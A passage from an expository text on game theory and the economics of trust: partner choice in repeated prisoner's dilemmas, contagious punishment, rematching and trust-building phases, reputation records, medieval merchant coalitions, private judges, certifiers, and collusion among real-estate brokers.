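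MOTH also did better than tit for tat. Tit for tat stays with a constant cheat and earns the punishment payoff game after game, while MOTH leaves to look for a better partner. Joyce and colleagues ran each strategy separately against programs that always cooperated and programs that always cheated. In long matches, MOTH finished with about 90% of the players and tit for tat with about 85%. When a few players of each entered a population of 300 others, MOTH ended up with about ten times as many players as tit for tat in matches of 10 or 20 games. In matches of five games, hardly any players of either type survived.

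Tit for tat, however, was better than MOTH at eliminating the constant cheats. Together with the program that always cooperated, it eliminated them in any match longer than 20 games, whereas some survived alongside MOTH even in the longest matches. A likely reason is that a player who leaves a cheat frees him to find another victim, while a player using tit for tat keeps him occupied.

Players can also be too quick to refuse each other. In simulations by Ashlock and colleagues, each of 30 players kept a running estimate of every other player's value as a partner, offered a game to the one it rated highest, and refused anyone it rated below a minimum. Most populations evolved almost complete cooperation. But when players tolerated little cheating, or when they lost few points by being refused or left alone, some populations ended with nobody playing at all.

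The sorting in the table works only while honest pairs stay together. Bankruptcies and moves keep sending honest traders back to the market, where a cheat can find them. The short matches in Joyce's simulation had the same effect, because they sent everyone back to look for a new partner. Graser, Fujiwara-Greve and colleagues (2024), in *Repeated games with partner choice*, explain that if newcomers' pasts are unknown, a player who cheats and leaves can invade any population that cooperates from the first meeting. In their simulations, however, the option to leave still raised average cooperation.

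## Why anonymous exit can weaken cooperation, 1992 to 2024

In Tullock's account, a cheat runs out of partners because people hear about him. In an anonymous market, new partners know nothing about his past. A builder who takes a deposit and disappears can do the same in the next town, and the more customers there are, the sooner he finds another.

### Punishing the whole market for one theft

Traders who cannot identify a cheat can still punish him by punishing everybody. Suppose an outsider pairs all the traders at random each month, and nobody recognizes anyone. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) showed that a community can sustain cooperation even when each member knows only his own experience. Everyone starts out honest, but anyone who receives a box of rubbish sends rubbish to every partner from then on. Those partners do the same, so the cheating spreads and eventually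 reaches the trader who started it. Game theorists call this contagious punishment.

The infection deters a theft only if it gets back to the thief soon enough to matter. With the parcel payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9, an honest trader can expect 20 points. The table gives rough estimates for a trader who starts cheating and never stops, assuming the infection spreads at its average pace.

| Traders in the market | Expected points from constant cheating |
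|---|---|
| 10 | 11 |
| 100 | 19 |
| 1,000 | 25 |
| 1,000,000 | 35 |

Honesty is only just worthwhile among 100 traders and not worthwhile among 1,000. But the number of infected traders roughly doubles each month at first, so a market a thousand times larger delays the punishment by only about ten months. A discount factor of 0.97 would keep even a million traders honest. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, explains that the patience required depends on the logarithm of the number of traders. In an infinite population, contagion does not deter cheating, because a cheat will almost certainly never meet anyone affected by his theft.

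Traders may also be unwilling to carry out the threat. A patient trader who receives rubbish may prefer to stay honest for a while, because cheating his next partner would speed up the collapse of a market he still profits from. Ellison (1994), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, solved this by making the punishment milder. In one version, a random event that everyone can see occasionally restarts honest trade. The restarts come just often enough that a trader in an honest market barely prefers not to cheat. Once some others are cheating, he has less to lose and prefers to cheat too. The restarts also keep a single mistake from ending cooperation for good, and Ellison showed that the scheme still works with small amounts of error.

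Wolitzky considers these results too optimistic for large groups. If each trader has some small, independent chance of being a habitual cheat, who defects whatever happens, a large market will contain many such cheats, and one more would hardly change how everyone else behaves. An ordinary trader could therefore imitate a habitual cheat and lose almost no future trade. If he still prefers his own strategy, it must already consist almost entirely of cheating. Takuo Sugaya and Wolitzky proved in 2020 that cooperation almost disappears in a sufficiently large market of this kind, however patient the traders are. Their result covers every possible strategy, not just contagion.

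Contagion is also hard to extend beyond the prisoner's dilemma. A diner who gets a bad meal in a large city has no reason to think that the next restaurant is bad too, so he keeps eating out and the contagion stops with him. In the parcel game, by contrast, a victim is willing to pass the cheating on because sending rubbish leaves him better off whatever the next partner does. Later theorists found strategies that work in games like the diner's, but these are much more complicated.

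### How easy replacement protects a cheat

In the market that Bester and Sákovics analyze, two traders who meet can keep exchanging parcels for as long as both want to. Either can leave at the end of any month, and the partnership can also end for outside reasons, with probability β. A trader without a partner earns nothing that month and finds one for the next month with probability α, the rematching rate. There are too many traders for contagion to work, and a new partner knows nothing about a trader's past.

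The worst a victim can do to a cheat here is to end the partnership, since a cheat who faced anything worse would leave. To see how much this costs him, let V be the value of having an honest partner at the start of a month and U the value of having none:

V = R + δ[(1 − β)V + βU]

U = δ[αV + (1 − α)U].

Subtracting one from the other gives the value of a partner:

V − U = R / (1 − δ(1 − α − β)).

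A trader who cheats gains T − R at once. In return he gives up a partner whom he would otherwise have kept with probability 1 − β, so honesty pays if

δ(1 − β)(V − U) ≥ T − R.

Substituting for V − U and rearranging gives an upper limit on the rematching rate:

α ≤ (1 − β)T/(T − R) − 1/δ.

Bester and Sákovics reach the same limit by comparing a lifetime of honesty with a lifetime of cheating. The two methods give the same result because a trader who gains by cheating one partner also gains by cheating the next.

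With T = 4, R = 2, a discount factor of 0.9 and a break-up rate of 0.1, the limit is about 0.69. Cheating always gains 2 points in this example, but the loss that follows shrinks as partners become easier to find.

| Rematching rate | Average months without a partner | Future points lost by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 5.8 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 0.69 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

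Even at a rate of 1, a cheat loses a month between partners, so he earns 4 points every other month, or an average of 2 points a month. An honest trader earns the same while he has a partner. But he also loses a month whenever a partner goes bankrupt or moves away, so the cheat earns more on average.

If players cannot find a new partner, the condition is the same as for a fixed pair, with a threshold discount factor of 0.56. The threshold rises to 0.77 at a rematching rate of 0.5, and at rates of 0.8 or above, no discount factor below 1 is high enough to sustain cooperation. In Tullock's market, where everyone heard of every cheat, plentiful partners instead strengthened cooperation.

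Shapiro and Stiglitz had used similar reasoning in 1984 to explain unemployment. If a dismissed worker could immediately find an equally good job, the threat of dismissal wouldn't stop him from shirking. Rachel Kranton (1996) applied this reasoning to trade between people who exchange favors. When most people deal only with familiar partners, few strangers are looking for someone to trade with, so a person who breaks a promise would struggle to find a new partner. A growing anonymous market can weaken such arrangements by giving him other people to trade with.

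### Making a new partnership costly

Above the limit, traders can still cooperate if starting a new partnership involves some loss. A cheat bears this loss after every theft, while an honest trader bears it only when a partnership ends for outside reasons. Economists have studied several forms of it, including a waiting period, a useless gift and a series of small early deals, and often call such an opening a trust-building phase.

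The simplest to analyze is the waiting period. Suppose a trader who leaves a partner finds a new one immediately, without losing even a month. Universal honesty from the first meeting cannot last in such a market, because cheating and moving on pays more. But suppose that new partners first spend n months sending each other rubbish, and become honest only if both have stayed. An established trader who cheats gains T − R and must then sit through n months of nothing with someone new. With w = δ(1 − β) as before, honesty pays if

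T − R ≤ R(w + w² + … + wⁿ).

In the running example, w is 0.81. A cheat gains 2 points and loses only 1.62 if he then has to wait one month. A two-month wait loses him 2.93, which is enough to make cheating unprofitable. However, 19% of pairs are in their first two months at any time, so the average payoff falls from 2 points a month to 1.62.

Takako Fujiwara-Greve and Masahiro Okuno-Fujiwara, in a model they circulated in 2005 and published in 2009, found that stable strategies must begin with such a phase. After it, players cooperate and keep a partner only as long as the partner cooperates too. Two months is more than the example strictly needs, and Fujiwara-Greve and Okuno-Fujiwara showed that a population can sometimes reduce this waste if some people wait one month less than others. The phase is called "trust-building" even though the partners exchange rubbish during it because, as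 Graser and colleagues point out, trust builds when both partners stay.

A gift at the start of a partnership can replace the wait. Carmichael and Macleod (1997), in *Gift giving and the evolution of cooperation*, showed that a custom of exchanging gifts can lead to trust even when the gifts are useless. Gifts of little use work better, because if new partners gave each other cash, a cheat would recover from each victim what he had just paid. An expensive dinner or an engraved ring costs the giver more than it is worth to the other person, so a cheat can't recover the full expense from the gift he receives. With immediate rematching, each trader in the example would have to give up about 2.5 points for every new partner. That averages 0.25 points a month, less than the trader would lose from the two-month wait.

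Partners can also begin with small orders and increase them, so a cheat who keeps changing partners never gets past the small orders. Ghosh and Ray (2023), in *The Social Equilibrium of Relational Arrangements*, show that when the stakes can vary freely, a new partnership is worth as much with a well-designed slow start as with the best possible gift.

All of these customs have the same weakness. Two people who have just met would both be better off skipping the dinner and starting full trade at once, as long as everyone else kept to the custom. If every pair did this, cheaters would again have nothing to lose. Bester and Sákovics avoid this problem by assuming that a trader who proposes skipping the gift arouses suspicion, because he would presumably propose the same to his next partner and so has little reason to be honest with this one. They acknowledge that without this belief, their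 equilibrium collapses into mutual cheating when partners are easy to find.

*Cooperation in Community Interaction Without Information Flows* (Ghosh and Ray, 1996) gives a less fragile reason for caution. In its model, some people care only about the present and always cheat. A new partner might be one of them, so each pair wants to start small for its own protection, whatever the custom is. A modest first order is enough to expose a short-sighted partner, who cheats even when little is at stake. Moneylenders in the Chambar district of Pakistan gave new clients "testing loans" for much the same purpose. Habitual cheats ruin contagious punishment, but they are useful here because they make everyone reluctant to go back to the pool of strangers. Wolitzky notes that they can sometimes make a slow start unnecessary, provided they are neither too rare nor too common.

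### Whether easier matching leaves traders better off

Bester and Sákovics found that a market with plentiful partners is usually no worse than one where partners are scarce, even though waiting and gifts are both wasteful. When partnerships keep breaking up for outside reasons, easier matching leaves fewer honest traders without a partner. The share who have a partner at any time is α/(α + β). In the running example, it rises from half at a rematching rate of 0.1 to 87% at the limit of 0.69. Easier matching is pure gain up to that limit because no gifts are necessary.

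Beyond the limit, each new pair has to waste something before it can cooperate. At a rematching rate of 0.9, the smallest gift that works is about 0.58 points from each partner, and at a rate of 1 it is 0.77. Bester and Sákovics show that, where both sides have to give gifts, easier matching still raises the average payoff if

T > R(1 + δ(1 − β)).

Because δ(1 − β) is always below 1, the condition holds whenever T is at least twice R, no matter how patient the traders are or how often partnerships break up. In the parcel game, T is just large enough to meet this threshold.

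A stronger temptation to cheat guarantees a benefit from competition, even though it makes traders worse off overall because they need larger gifts. When matching is easier, a cheat who must give a gift each time waits less for his next victim, but he also has to give the next gift sooner. A strong temptation makes the gift large, so giving it sooner offsets more of what he gains from the shorter wait. The required gift then grows more slowly as matching improves.

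The guarantee covers only the direction of the change, and the change can be tiny. In the running example, raising the rematching rate from 0.69 to 1 increases the share of traders with a partner from 87% to 91%. Without gifts, this would have raised the average payoff from 1.75 to 1.82 points a month. With gifts, the average payoff rises by about 0.002. In an example from Bester and Sákovics, T is only 1.4 times R, half of all partnerships break up each period, and the discount factor is 0.9. Going from the limit to perfect matching then lowers the average payoff by about 0.2%. In both cases, almost all the benefit of plentiful partners comes before traders need any gifts.

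The scarcer side of the market bears more of the burden of building trust. Suppose there are 100 wholesalers and 120 growers, a tenth of partnerships end each month, and a wholesaler without a grower finds one with probability 0.9. At any time, 90 pairs are trading, while 10 wholesalers and 30 growers are looking for a partner. Nine new pairs form each month, so a grower's chance of finding a wholesaler is only 0.3. This is well below the limit of 0.69, so growers can be honest without giving up anything, but wholesalers must give up 0.58 points on each new partnership to be credible. Better matching may therefore hurt the scarcer side while helping the other, but Bester and Sákovics show that it cannot help the scarcer side while hurting the other.

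In the bicycle market, by contrast, Ann, on the crowded side, had more reason to default because competition had raised the price she paid. Bester and Sákovics leave out this effect by giving both partners the same fixed payoffs. In a market where wholesalers could also use their position to push prices down, growers might be the ones nobody could trust.

### Why leaving raised cooperation in simulations

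These models describe what self-interested traders can sustain once everyone follows the same custom, but not how the custom arises or how long it survives when some people depart from it. Graser and colleagues studied this by simulating how strategies evolve among 100 players. A player who cooperates loses 1 point, and the partner gains b points. Each player follows a small set of rules that determines what to do after each of the partner's moves. Players who earn more points leave more offspring, and occasional mutations alter the rules. In one set of runs, players could only cooperate or defect. In the other, they could also leave and take a new partner, who knew nothing of the past.

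Because rematching takes no time in these simulations, no equilibrium with the option to leave has everyone cooperating from the first round. Yet the option did not reduce average cooperation at any of the roughly 2,400 combinations of b and break-up rate tested. On average across them, cooperation was 42% higher with the option than without it.

Graser and colleagues warn against giving much weight to the exact figure of 42%. They varied b from 1 to 6 and report that stopping at 5 would have made the difference larger, while going on to 7 would have made it smaller. This is probably because cooperation often evolves without the option to leave when it is very profitable, so adding that option can increase cooperation less. The 42% is also a relative increase averaged over very different conditions, including some in which no cooperative equilibrium exists with or without leaving, so it can't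 be used to predict what would happen in any particular market.

Part of the increase comes from cooperators sorting themselves into lasting pairs, as MOTH players did. Two strategies, "leavers" and "stayers", both defect in the first round and cooperate afterward. If the partner then cheats, a leaver finds someone else, while a stayer defects for the rest of the partnership. Two leavers who meet stay together until something outside their control separates them, but a leaver drops a constant cheat after two rounds. If b is 3, four partnerships in five survive each round, and the population is half leavers and half constant cheats, a leaver spends about 74% of rounds with another leaver. If stayers replaced the leavers, a stayer would spend only 50% of rounds with another stayer, because stayers never leave cheats.

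Graser and colleagues' payoff formulas show when this matters. The table shows how many more points per round, on average, each strategy earns than constant cheats.

| Constant cheats in the population | Leavers' lead | Stayers' lead |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.27 | 1.12 |
| 12% | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| 88% | 0.28 | 0.00 |

When cheats are rare, staying works better because it ties each cheat to a single victim, as tit for tat did in Joyce's simulation. But when cheats are common, stayers spend much of their time stuck with them, while leavers still find one another. Graser and colleagues prove that when leavers, stayers and constant cheats compete, leavers do better than stayers whenever cooperation is on its way to winning.

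Cooperation in the simulations never lasts. When everyone cooperates, nobody has to punish, so players who have lost the ability to punish earn as much as the rest and may spread by chance. If enough of them accumulate, cheats take over. This takes longer on average when the population includes leavers. If some leavers are still present when the first cheats appear, those leavers keep finding each other, and the players who cannot punish become less common.

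Leaving also helps a population recover after cooperation has collapsed. When everyone defects, a player who defects and then leaves does no worse than one who defects and stays, so this habit can spread by chance. Once it has spread, a player who stays can be recognized as different. A mutant who defects once, stays, and cooperates if the partner has also stayed loses nothing against the others, because they leave before he cooperates. When two such mutants meet, they begin to cooperate. This can happen even if partnerships tend to be short, whereas in a fixed pair a player must risk cooperating first and needs enough later rounds to make the risk worthwhile.

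In these simulations, players never misread a move or defect by accident. A leaver who mistook one cooperative move for a defection would abandon a good partner and have to start again with a stranger.

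## How records, judges and brokers restore the penalty for cheating

In an anonymous market, a cheat loses one partner and starts looking for another. Now suppose that every theft goes into a public record, everyone checks it, and nobody ever deals with a listed cheat again. Everything else stays the same, including the equations for V, the value of having an honest partner, and U, the value of having none. Solving them for V gives

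V = R(1 − δ(1 − α)) / [(1 − δ)(1 − δ(1 − α − β))].

V, the value of a trader's good standing, rises as partners become easier to find. A cheat collects T and earns nothing afterward, so a trader does at least as well by staying honest if V is at least T. In the running example, T is 4 and the discount factor is 0.9. The table compares what a cheat loses with and without the record, and he gains 2 points in either case.

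| Rematching rate | Value of good standing | Future points lost if nobody hears of the theft | Future points lost if everybody hears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 10.5 | 8.5 | 8.5 |
| 0.1 | 13.6 | 5.8 | 11.6 |
| 0.5 | 17.2 | 2.5 | 15.2 |
| 1 | 18.3 | 1.5 | 16.3 |

Extra partners weaken the penalty for cheating when nobody hears about it, but strengthen it when everybody does, as in Tullock's market. At a rematching rate of 1, a record makes honesty the better choice at any discount factor above about 0.52, whereas without one no discount factor below 1 is high enough.

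The record can also miss most thefts and still work. Let ρ be the chance that a theft goes on the record. A cheat always loses his present partner, and with probability ρ he also loses all his later trade, which is worth δU. Honesty pays if

δ(1 − β)(V − U) + ρδU ≥ T − R.

At a rematching rate of 1, losing the partner takes 1.49 points from a cheater, so the record only has to add the other 0.51 to the penalty. The later trade is worth 14.9 points, so a chance of about 3.5% of losing it is enough.

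This figure is so low because the exclusion is permanent. If traders took a cheat back after one extra month, the record would have to catch 35% of thefts, and after three months, 13%. Under Tullock's conditions, where a cheat had a new chance each month to go unrecognized, the figure was about 56%. With a permanent record, 11% would be enough even if the cheat could replace a partner at once. But permanent exclusion also harms anyone wrongly accused. If one honest month in a hundred led to a false entry, the value of good standing would fall from 18.3 points to 17.0.

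Traders must also be willing to punish a cheat who has done them no harm. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) gives a rule that makes this worthwhile. The cheat must send sound goods to his next partner, who sends him rubbish in return, and he is then back in good standing. Anyone who fails to carry out the punishment is punished the same way. With the parcel payoffs, the rule works at any discount factor of at least two-thirds, however the traders are paired and even if no two of them ever meet again. However, each trader must know how his partner behaved in his previous trade.

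### Paying extra for a good name

Even a perfect record would not have made Ann pay for her bicycles once Ben bid the price up to 10, because honest trade no longer earned her anything. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) showed that, for the same reason, sellers stay honest only if the price is far enough above cost that losing future sales would hurt them more than cheating would help.

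Rasmusen (2005), in *Reputation and Repeated Games with Symmetric Information*, works out the limit in a simple case. Good quality costs a seller c per item and bad quality costs nothing. Buyers can't tell them apart before paying, but they never return to a seller who has cheated. If each period's money arrives at the end of the period and the interest rate is r, honesty pays if

(p − c)/r ≥ p/(1 + r), which simplifies to p ≥ (1 + r)c.

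A discount factor of 0.9 corresponds to an interest rate of one-ninth. At that rate, a restaurant that spends 9 dollars on good ingredients must charge at least 10 dollars for the meal, or it would gain by cheating. At a price of 10 dollars, a profit of 1 dollar in every period, starting now, is worth 10 dollars today, the same as a single payment for a meal made from worthless ingredients.

A rival could try to win customers by charging 9.50 dollars, but diners would realize that at this price he would do better to cheat, and they would stay away. Competition therefore cannot push the price below 10 dollars, but it can still use up the profit in other ways. In Rasmusen's version, new restaurants open until the extra dollar per meal just covers the cost of opening. Klein and Leffler suggested that firms spend the money on things useful only to their own brand.

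In *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, Shapiro (1983) argues that the premium also repays a seller for building a reputation. A new seller must sell good products at a low price until buyers trust him, and only then can he charge more. The low initial price deters cheats in the same way as a gift between new partners.

### Why a trusted seller keeps trying

A mechanic who makes an honest effort may still miss the fault, and a careless one may find it by luck. Customers then have to judge a seller by his results, and a long record of success can remove his reason to work hard.

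Suppose a good firm satisfies its customers 70% of the time if it tries, while a bad firm never tries and satisfies them 35% of the time. Only 5% of new firms are good. After ten successes in a row, a customer can be 98% sure that the firm is good. If the next job goes wrong, she is still 96% sure, and her expected chance of satisfaction next time is 68.6%, compared with 69.7% if the job had gone well. A monopolist whose price depends on its customers' opinion would therefore lose almost nothing by failing, so it would stop trying. Customers can foresee this, so they never believe that it will try.

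*Reputation and Competition* (Hörner, 2002), the source of these percentages, shows that competition can solve the problem. If another firm charges the same price and has never failed, the customer leaves because its 69.7% is higher than her own firm's 68.6%. However good she thinks her firm is, she switches if she thinks another is better. A firm therefore keeps trying because it would lose its customers after a single failure.

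In Hörner's model, customers see only what each firm charges and whether it still has customers, not one another's experiences. Even this very limited public record prevents a firm that has lost all its customers from passing itself off as an established one. New firms have to start by paying their customers. If effort costs a firm 0.1 and a satisfactory result is worth 1 to a customer, a new firm pays each customer 0.1, while the price charged by a firm with a long run of successes approaches 0.23.

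This discipline is wasteful because good firms fail 30% of the time, so 30% of them lose all their customers and close each period, even when nearly everyone is sure they are good. It is also fragile because the difference between 69.7% and 68.6% shrinks toward zero as a firm's record grows longer. Even a small fixed cost of switching will eventually exceed the benefit, and then customers stay and the firm stops trying. Hörner also found that effort is harder to sustain if a firm can keep its customers after a failure by cutting its price.

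### Merchants who write to each other

In the eleventh century, Jewish merchants known as the Maghribi traders traded around the Mediterranean. A merchant in Egypt who shipped goods to Sicily relied on an agent there to sell them, and the agent could lie about the price. In *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, Avner Greif (1989) used the merchants' letters to argue that they controlled their agents by hiring one another, sharing news of who had behaved badly, and refusing to employ anyone who had cheated a member of the group. Greif reported that in about 1055, traders as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with an agent in Jerusalem accused of embezzlement, and resumed only after he paid compensation.

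Attarian counts the Maghribi coalition among the historical evidence that markets can police themselves. But the economic historians Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie reexamined the letters, found little sign of boycotts by the whole group, and argued that the traders also relied on courts. Greif replied that they had misread the letters and that courts mattered little in dealings with agents. The small number of boycotts could mean that the threat hardly existed or that it worked, since a boycott that everyone fears should seldom be necessary.

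Janet Landa described a similar arrangement among Chinese rubber dealers in Singapore and Malaysia in *A Theory of the Ethnically Homogeneous Middleman Group* (1981). The dealers gave credit to relatives and to people from the same clan or dialect group, but wanted cash from outsiders. Shared ethnicity was an easy way to identify people whose past they could ask about and who would suffer if the community turned against them.

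A group like this gives up some possible partners in return for better information about the rest, which can be worthwhile in the running example. In a closed group with a rematching rate of 0.5, a trader's good name is worth 17.2 points if everyone hears about every theft, so he has a strong reason to protect it. In an anonymous market with a rematching rate of 1, traders can't be honest from the first meeting. Closed groups are much worse for an honest outsider, who has to pay cash because nobody in the group knows anything about him.

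### A judge who keeps a list

Letters are not enough when thousands of merchants come from many towns. Milgrom, North and Weingast modeled a cheaper arrangement, inspired by the fairs in the Champagne region of France, where merchants from across Europe met in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. In their model, a trader meets a new partner every period, never meets the same one twice, and knows nothing about anyone's past. Everyone cheats unless they have the help of a judge, who has no power to force anyone to do anything.

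1. **Query.** Each trader may pay the judge to find out whether the other has an unpaid judgment against him. Both of them learn who has asked.
2. **Trade.** They exchange goods, honestly or not.
3. **Complaint.** A trader who was honest and got cheated may pay to bring a complaint, but only if he made a query beforehand.
4. **Judgment.** The judge finds out what happened and awards damages.
5. **Payment.** The cheat pays or refuses. If he refuses, the judge adds him to the list.

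Traders deal honestly only if both have made a query and neither is on the list. A trader who skips the query saves the fee but gets cheated, so he makes one for his own sake. This matters because each query also helps everyone else. Being on the list would not hurt a cheat if nobody checked it.

Some numbers show what the system needs. Take the parcel payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9, and suppose that a query costs 0.2 points and a complaint costs 1. Moving wealth between distant towns is expensive, so a cheat has to give up 2 points for every point his victim receives. Three conditions must hold:

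- The cheat's payment must cost him at least the 2 points he gained by cheating.
- The victim must receive at least 1 point, or he will not bother to complain.
- Paying must cost the cheat no more than his future honest trade is worth. He would earn 1.8 points a month after paying for the query, which makes 16.2 in all.

Any award between 1 and 8.1 points meets all three. A larger award would make things worse, because the cheat would leave for good instead of paying, and his victim would foresee this and not complain to the judge about the theft. At the fairs, too, judges had to keep awards below what a merchant expected to gain from coming back.

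The system can work in much harsher conditions. In one case that Milgrom and colleagues calculate, cheating pays seven times as much as an honest exchange, a query costs a third of the honest profit, a complaint costs three times that profit, and half of any payment is lost on the way. A discount factor of 0.9 is still just enough to keep traders honest. When everyone follows the rules, nobody complains or pays damages, so traders pay only for the queries.

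The judge could misuse the list by threatening to report an honest trader as a debtor unless the trader pays a bribe. Milgrom, North and Weingast show that traders can resist if they all expect that anyone who pays once will have to pay every time. A trader who paid would then have no future profits to protect, so he would cheat his current partner and ignore the judgment. This would bring him at most 3.8 points, minus whatever he paid the judge. If he refuses and stays at home for a month, he keeps a future worth 16.2 points. He therefore refuses, and the judge loses his fee and gets no bribe.

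Milgrom, North and Weingast thought bribes from guilty traders would be the hardest kind of corruption to prevent, and they did not solve the problem. A merchant with an unpaid judgment can profit from cheating someone else if the judge hides his record, so he and the judge can share the proceeds.

The history is also in dispute. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, concluded that public institutions, not private judges, enforced contracts at the fairs. Truth on the Market's *‘The Law Merchant,’ by Milgrom, North, & Weingast* (2025), a review of the model, mentions research casting doubt on whether the merchants' private law ever existed as a legal code. The model shows that a judge without police powers could keep strangers honest, but the fairs are weak evidence that one did. The model also suggests why states took over enforcement.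 When a court can seize a debtor's property, traders don't have to pay to check every partner.

### Credit bureaus, brands and expert dealers

Credit bureaus keep a similar list for lenders. Lewis Tappan, a New York silk merchant, started the Mercantile Agency in 1841 to sell reports on whether storekeepers in distant towns paid their debts, and it later became part of Dun & Bradstreet. Many bureaus let a lender see other lenders' records only if it supplies its own. Like the rule that only a trader who has made a query may complain, this requirement gets people to do something useful for everyone by giving them something they want.

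Bureaus don't usually keep negative records forever. In the United States, most missed payments disappear from a credit report after seven years. This doesn't have to weaken the penalty much. In the running example, shutting a cheat out for only a year would raise the required chance of recording a theft from 3.5% to 4.8%.

A brand can do the same for customers who will never come back. A driver whose car breaks down in a strange town knows nothing about the local mechanics, and they have little reason to treat her well. In *How Markets Produce Trust* (1997), Daniel Klein explains why she might go to a branch of Meineke, a national chain of repair shops. She won't visit this garage again, but she may visit another branch, and the parent company handles complaints. He argues that Meineke has a sign at the highway exit because it can make money by solving the problem of trust.

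An intermediary can also vouch for others. Attarian describes a study by the economist J. Bradford DeLong, who found that a company's shares were worth more if partners of the bank J. P. Morgan sat on its board. DeLong attributed at least part of the difference to the bank's reputation for honesty and good judgment.

This only moves the problem of trust from the trader to the person who vouches for him, but that person often has more to lose, like Smith's dealer with 20 contracts a day. Suppose a broker vouches for 100 deals a month and earns 0.1 points on each. At a monthly discount factor of 0.9, his future business is worth 90 points. A cheat whom nobody else will deal with can gain 4 points from one more victim, so he will offer the broker at most 4 for a false recommendation. The broker should refuse if the chance that the lie will come out and ruin him is more than about 4.4%.

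Some intermediaries buy the goods and resell them. A used-car dealer handles far more cars than a family does, so he has more reason to learn how to inspect them. *Middlemen as Experts* (Biglaiser, 1993) analyzes bargaining in which sellers know more than buyers about the goods, and shows that such an expert can leave the market better off. *Middlemen as Guarantors of Quality* (Biglaiser and Friedman, 1994) finds that middlemen can also reduce producers' temptation to lower quality, in some cases even though they make selling more expensive.

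Biglaiser later described a case where a dealer's expertise does harm. Suppose well-kept cars are worth 10,000 dollars, neglected ones are worth 2,000, and a dealer can always tell which is which. Private buyers will assume that any car they see is one the dealer turned down, so they offer 2,000. The owner of a well-kept car then has no better offer, and the dealer can buy it for little more than 2,000, so owners gain almost nothing from looking after their cars. Biglaiser and Li (2018), in *Middlemen*, showed that a dealer who judges quality perfectly always has this effect in their model, while one who makes mistakes may increase or reduce owners' effort.

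### Inflated ratings and empty certificates

A profit-maximizing certifier may tell buyers little. Lizzeri (1999), in *Information revelation and certification intermediaries*, showed that under a range of conditions, a certifier with no competitors earns the most by revealing only whether quality is above some minimum. The certifier can still take a large share of the gains from trade.

Half the cars in a market are worth 10,000 dollars and half are worth 2,000. Only the owners know which, and buyers assume that a car without a certificate is a bad one. An inspector offers every owner the same certificate for 4,000 dollars without looking at the car. If all the owners buy it, certified cars are worth 6,000 dollars on average and sell for that. Each owner keeps 2,000 after the fee, the same as he would get without a certificate, so he has no reason to refuse. The inspector keeps the other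 4,000, and buyers learn nothing about which cars are good. If owners could choose how well to maintain their cars, this certificate would give them no reason to maintain them well.

Credit rating agencies have raised the opposite worry, that a certificate might be false. After the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, regulators suspected that agencies inflated ratings because their fees depended on the result. They proposed a flat fee, paid in advance whatever the rating.

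Pollrich and Strausz (*The irrelevance of fee structures for certification*, 2023) found that a flat fee can make a market less transparent. If the inspector may charge according to the result, he can identify every car correctly and charge the owner of each good car 8,000 dollars and the other owners nothing. That also brings in 4,000 dollars per car on average. If he has to charge everyone the same, no owner of a bad car will pay 4,000 dollars to have it exposed, so the inspector makes the certificate vague again. His profit is the same, and every car still gets sold.

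Pollrich and Strausz assume that the certifier always applies his stated rules honestly, so they do not show that flat fees fail to prevent false ratings. Flat fees may prevent them, but the honest ratings that buyers get may be almost useless.

### Competition among brokers

Lizzeri found that competition among certifiers can lead to full disclosure, whereas a monopolist reveals only the minimum. But how much buyers learn also depends heavily on who chooses the test. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2018) studied sellers who can choose the test for their product but do not yet know how good it is. Simple pass/fail tests are then likely to dominate the market, and a public authority could improve the outcome by raising the passing standard.

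Adding expert middlemen doesn't necessarily help owners. In Biglaiser and Li's model, sellers make the least effort when there are many middlemen or when a single middleman never makes a mistake.

Competition between people who keep lists of cheats can weaken the penalty for cheating. Milgrom, North and Weingast point out that a small fair competing with Champagne would have attracted merchants who came once, cheated, and went back to Champagne, where they were still in good standing. If two judges each list only the thefts reported to them, a merchant can cheat once in each market before both have listed him. Lenders would have the same problem with two credit bureaus that did not exchange records. Competing list-keepers could share their records, but each would then have less exclusive information to sell.

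Competition doesn't always bring down fees, either. Real estate brokers in the United States have long charged about 6% of the price of a house, usually split between the buyer's broker and the seller's. Hatfield, Kominers and Lowery (2019), in *Collusion in Brokered Markets*, asked why the rate had stayed the same for decades, although the work had become easier and almost anyone could enter the business. They argue that the buyer's broker and the seller's broker have to cooperate to complete a sale, so if a broker cuts his fee, the others can punish him by refusing to work with him.

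Suppose a sale is worth 3 points to the buyer and 5 to the seller, and one broker can represent at most a fifth of the buyers and a sixth of the sellers. A buyer who signs up with a boycotted broker can reach at most a sixth of the houses for sale, so a small discount will not tempt her. The other brokers lose little by refusing to deal with him, because each has only a small share of the clients, and they expect to keep earning high fees as long as they all refuse. If any of them breaks the boycott, fees fall to cost. Hatfield and colleagues show that with these numbers and reasonably patient brokers, the buyer's and seller's fees can together stay at about 6.7 of the 8 points, however many brokers enter the market.

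The boycotts that keep merchants honest also keep brokers' fees high. Everyone can see what a broker charges, and his colleagues shun him if he gives a discount, as they might shun a trader who steals. Better information about conduct therefore helps clients only if the punished conduct harms them.

Changing the rules can reduce the fees. Ten American states had laws that stopped a buyer's broker from sharing his commission with the buyer, and Hatfield, Kominers and Lowery found that such laws make collusion easier. Repealing them would lower fees but not end the collusion. In their analysis, banning payments from the seller's broker to the buyer's broker would make buyers pay more and sellers less, and brokers would earn less overall. In 2024, the National Association of Realtors agreed to pay 418 million dollars to settle lawsuits over commissions, and to stop brokers from advertising such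 payments in shared listing databases. A seller can still agree to pay the buyer's broker, so the settlement falls short of a ban.

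## Partner choice in biology and evolving networks

Many animals and plants exchange food, shelter or services with partners they are free to leave, without the records and rules that judges, brokers and credit bureaus need. From the early 1980s, most biologists studied such exchanges as a repeated prisoner's dilemma between two animals. This approach could explain how an animal keeps a partner from cheating, but not how the two became partners or why one often gives more than the other.

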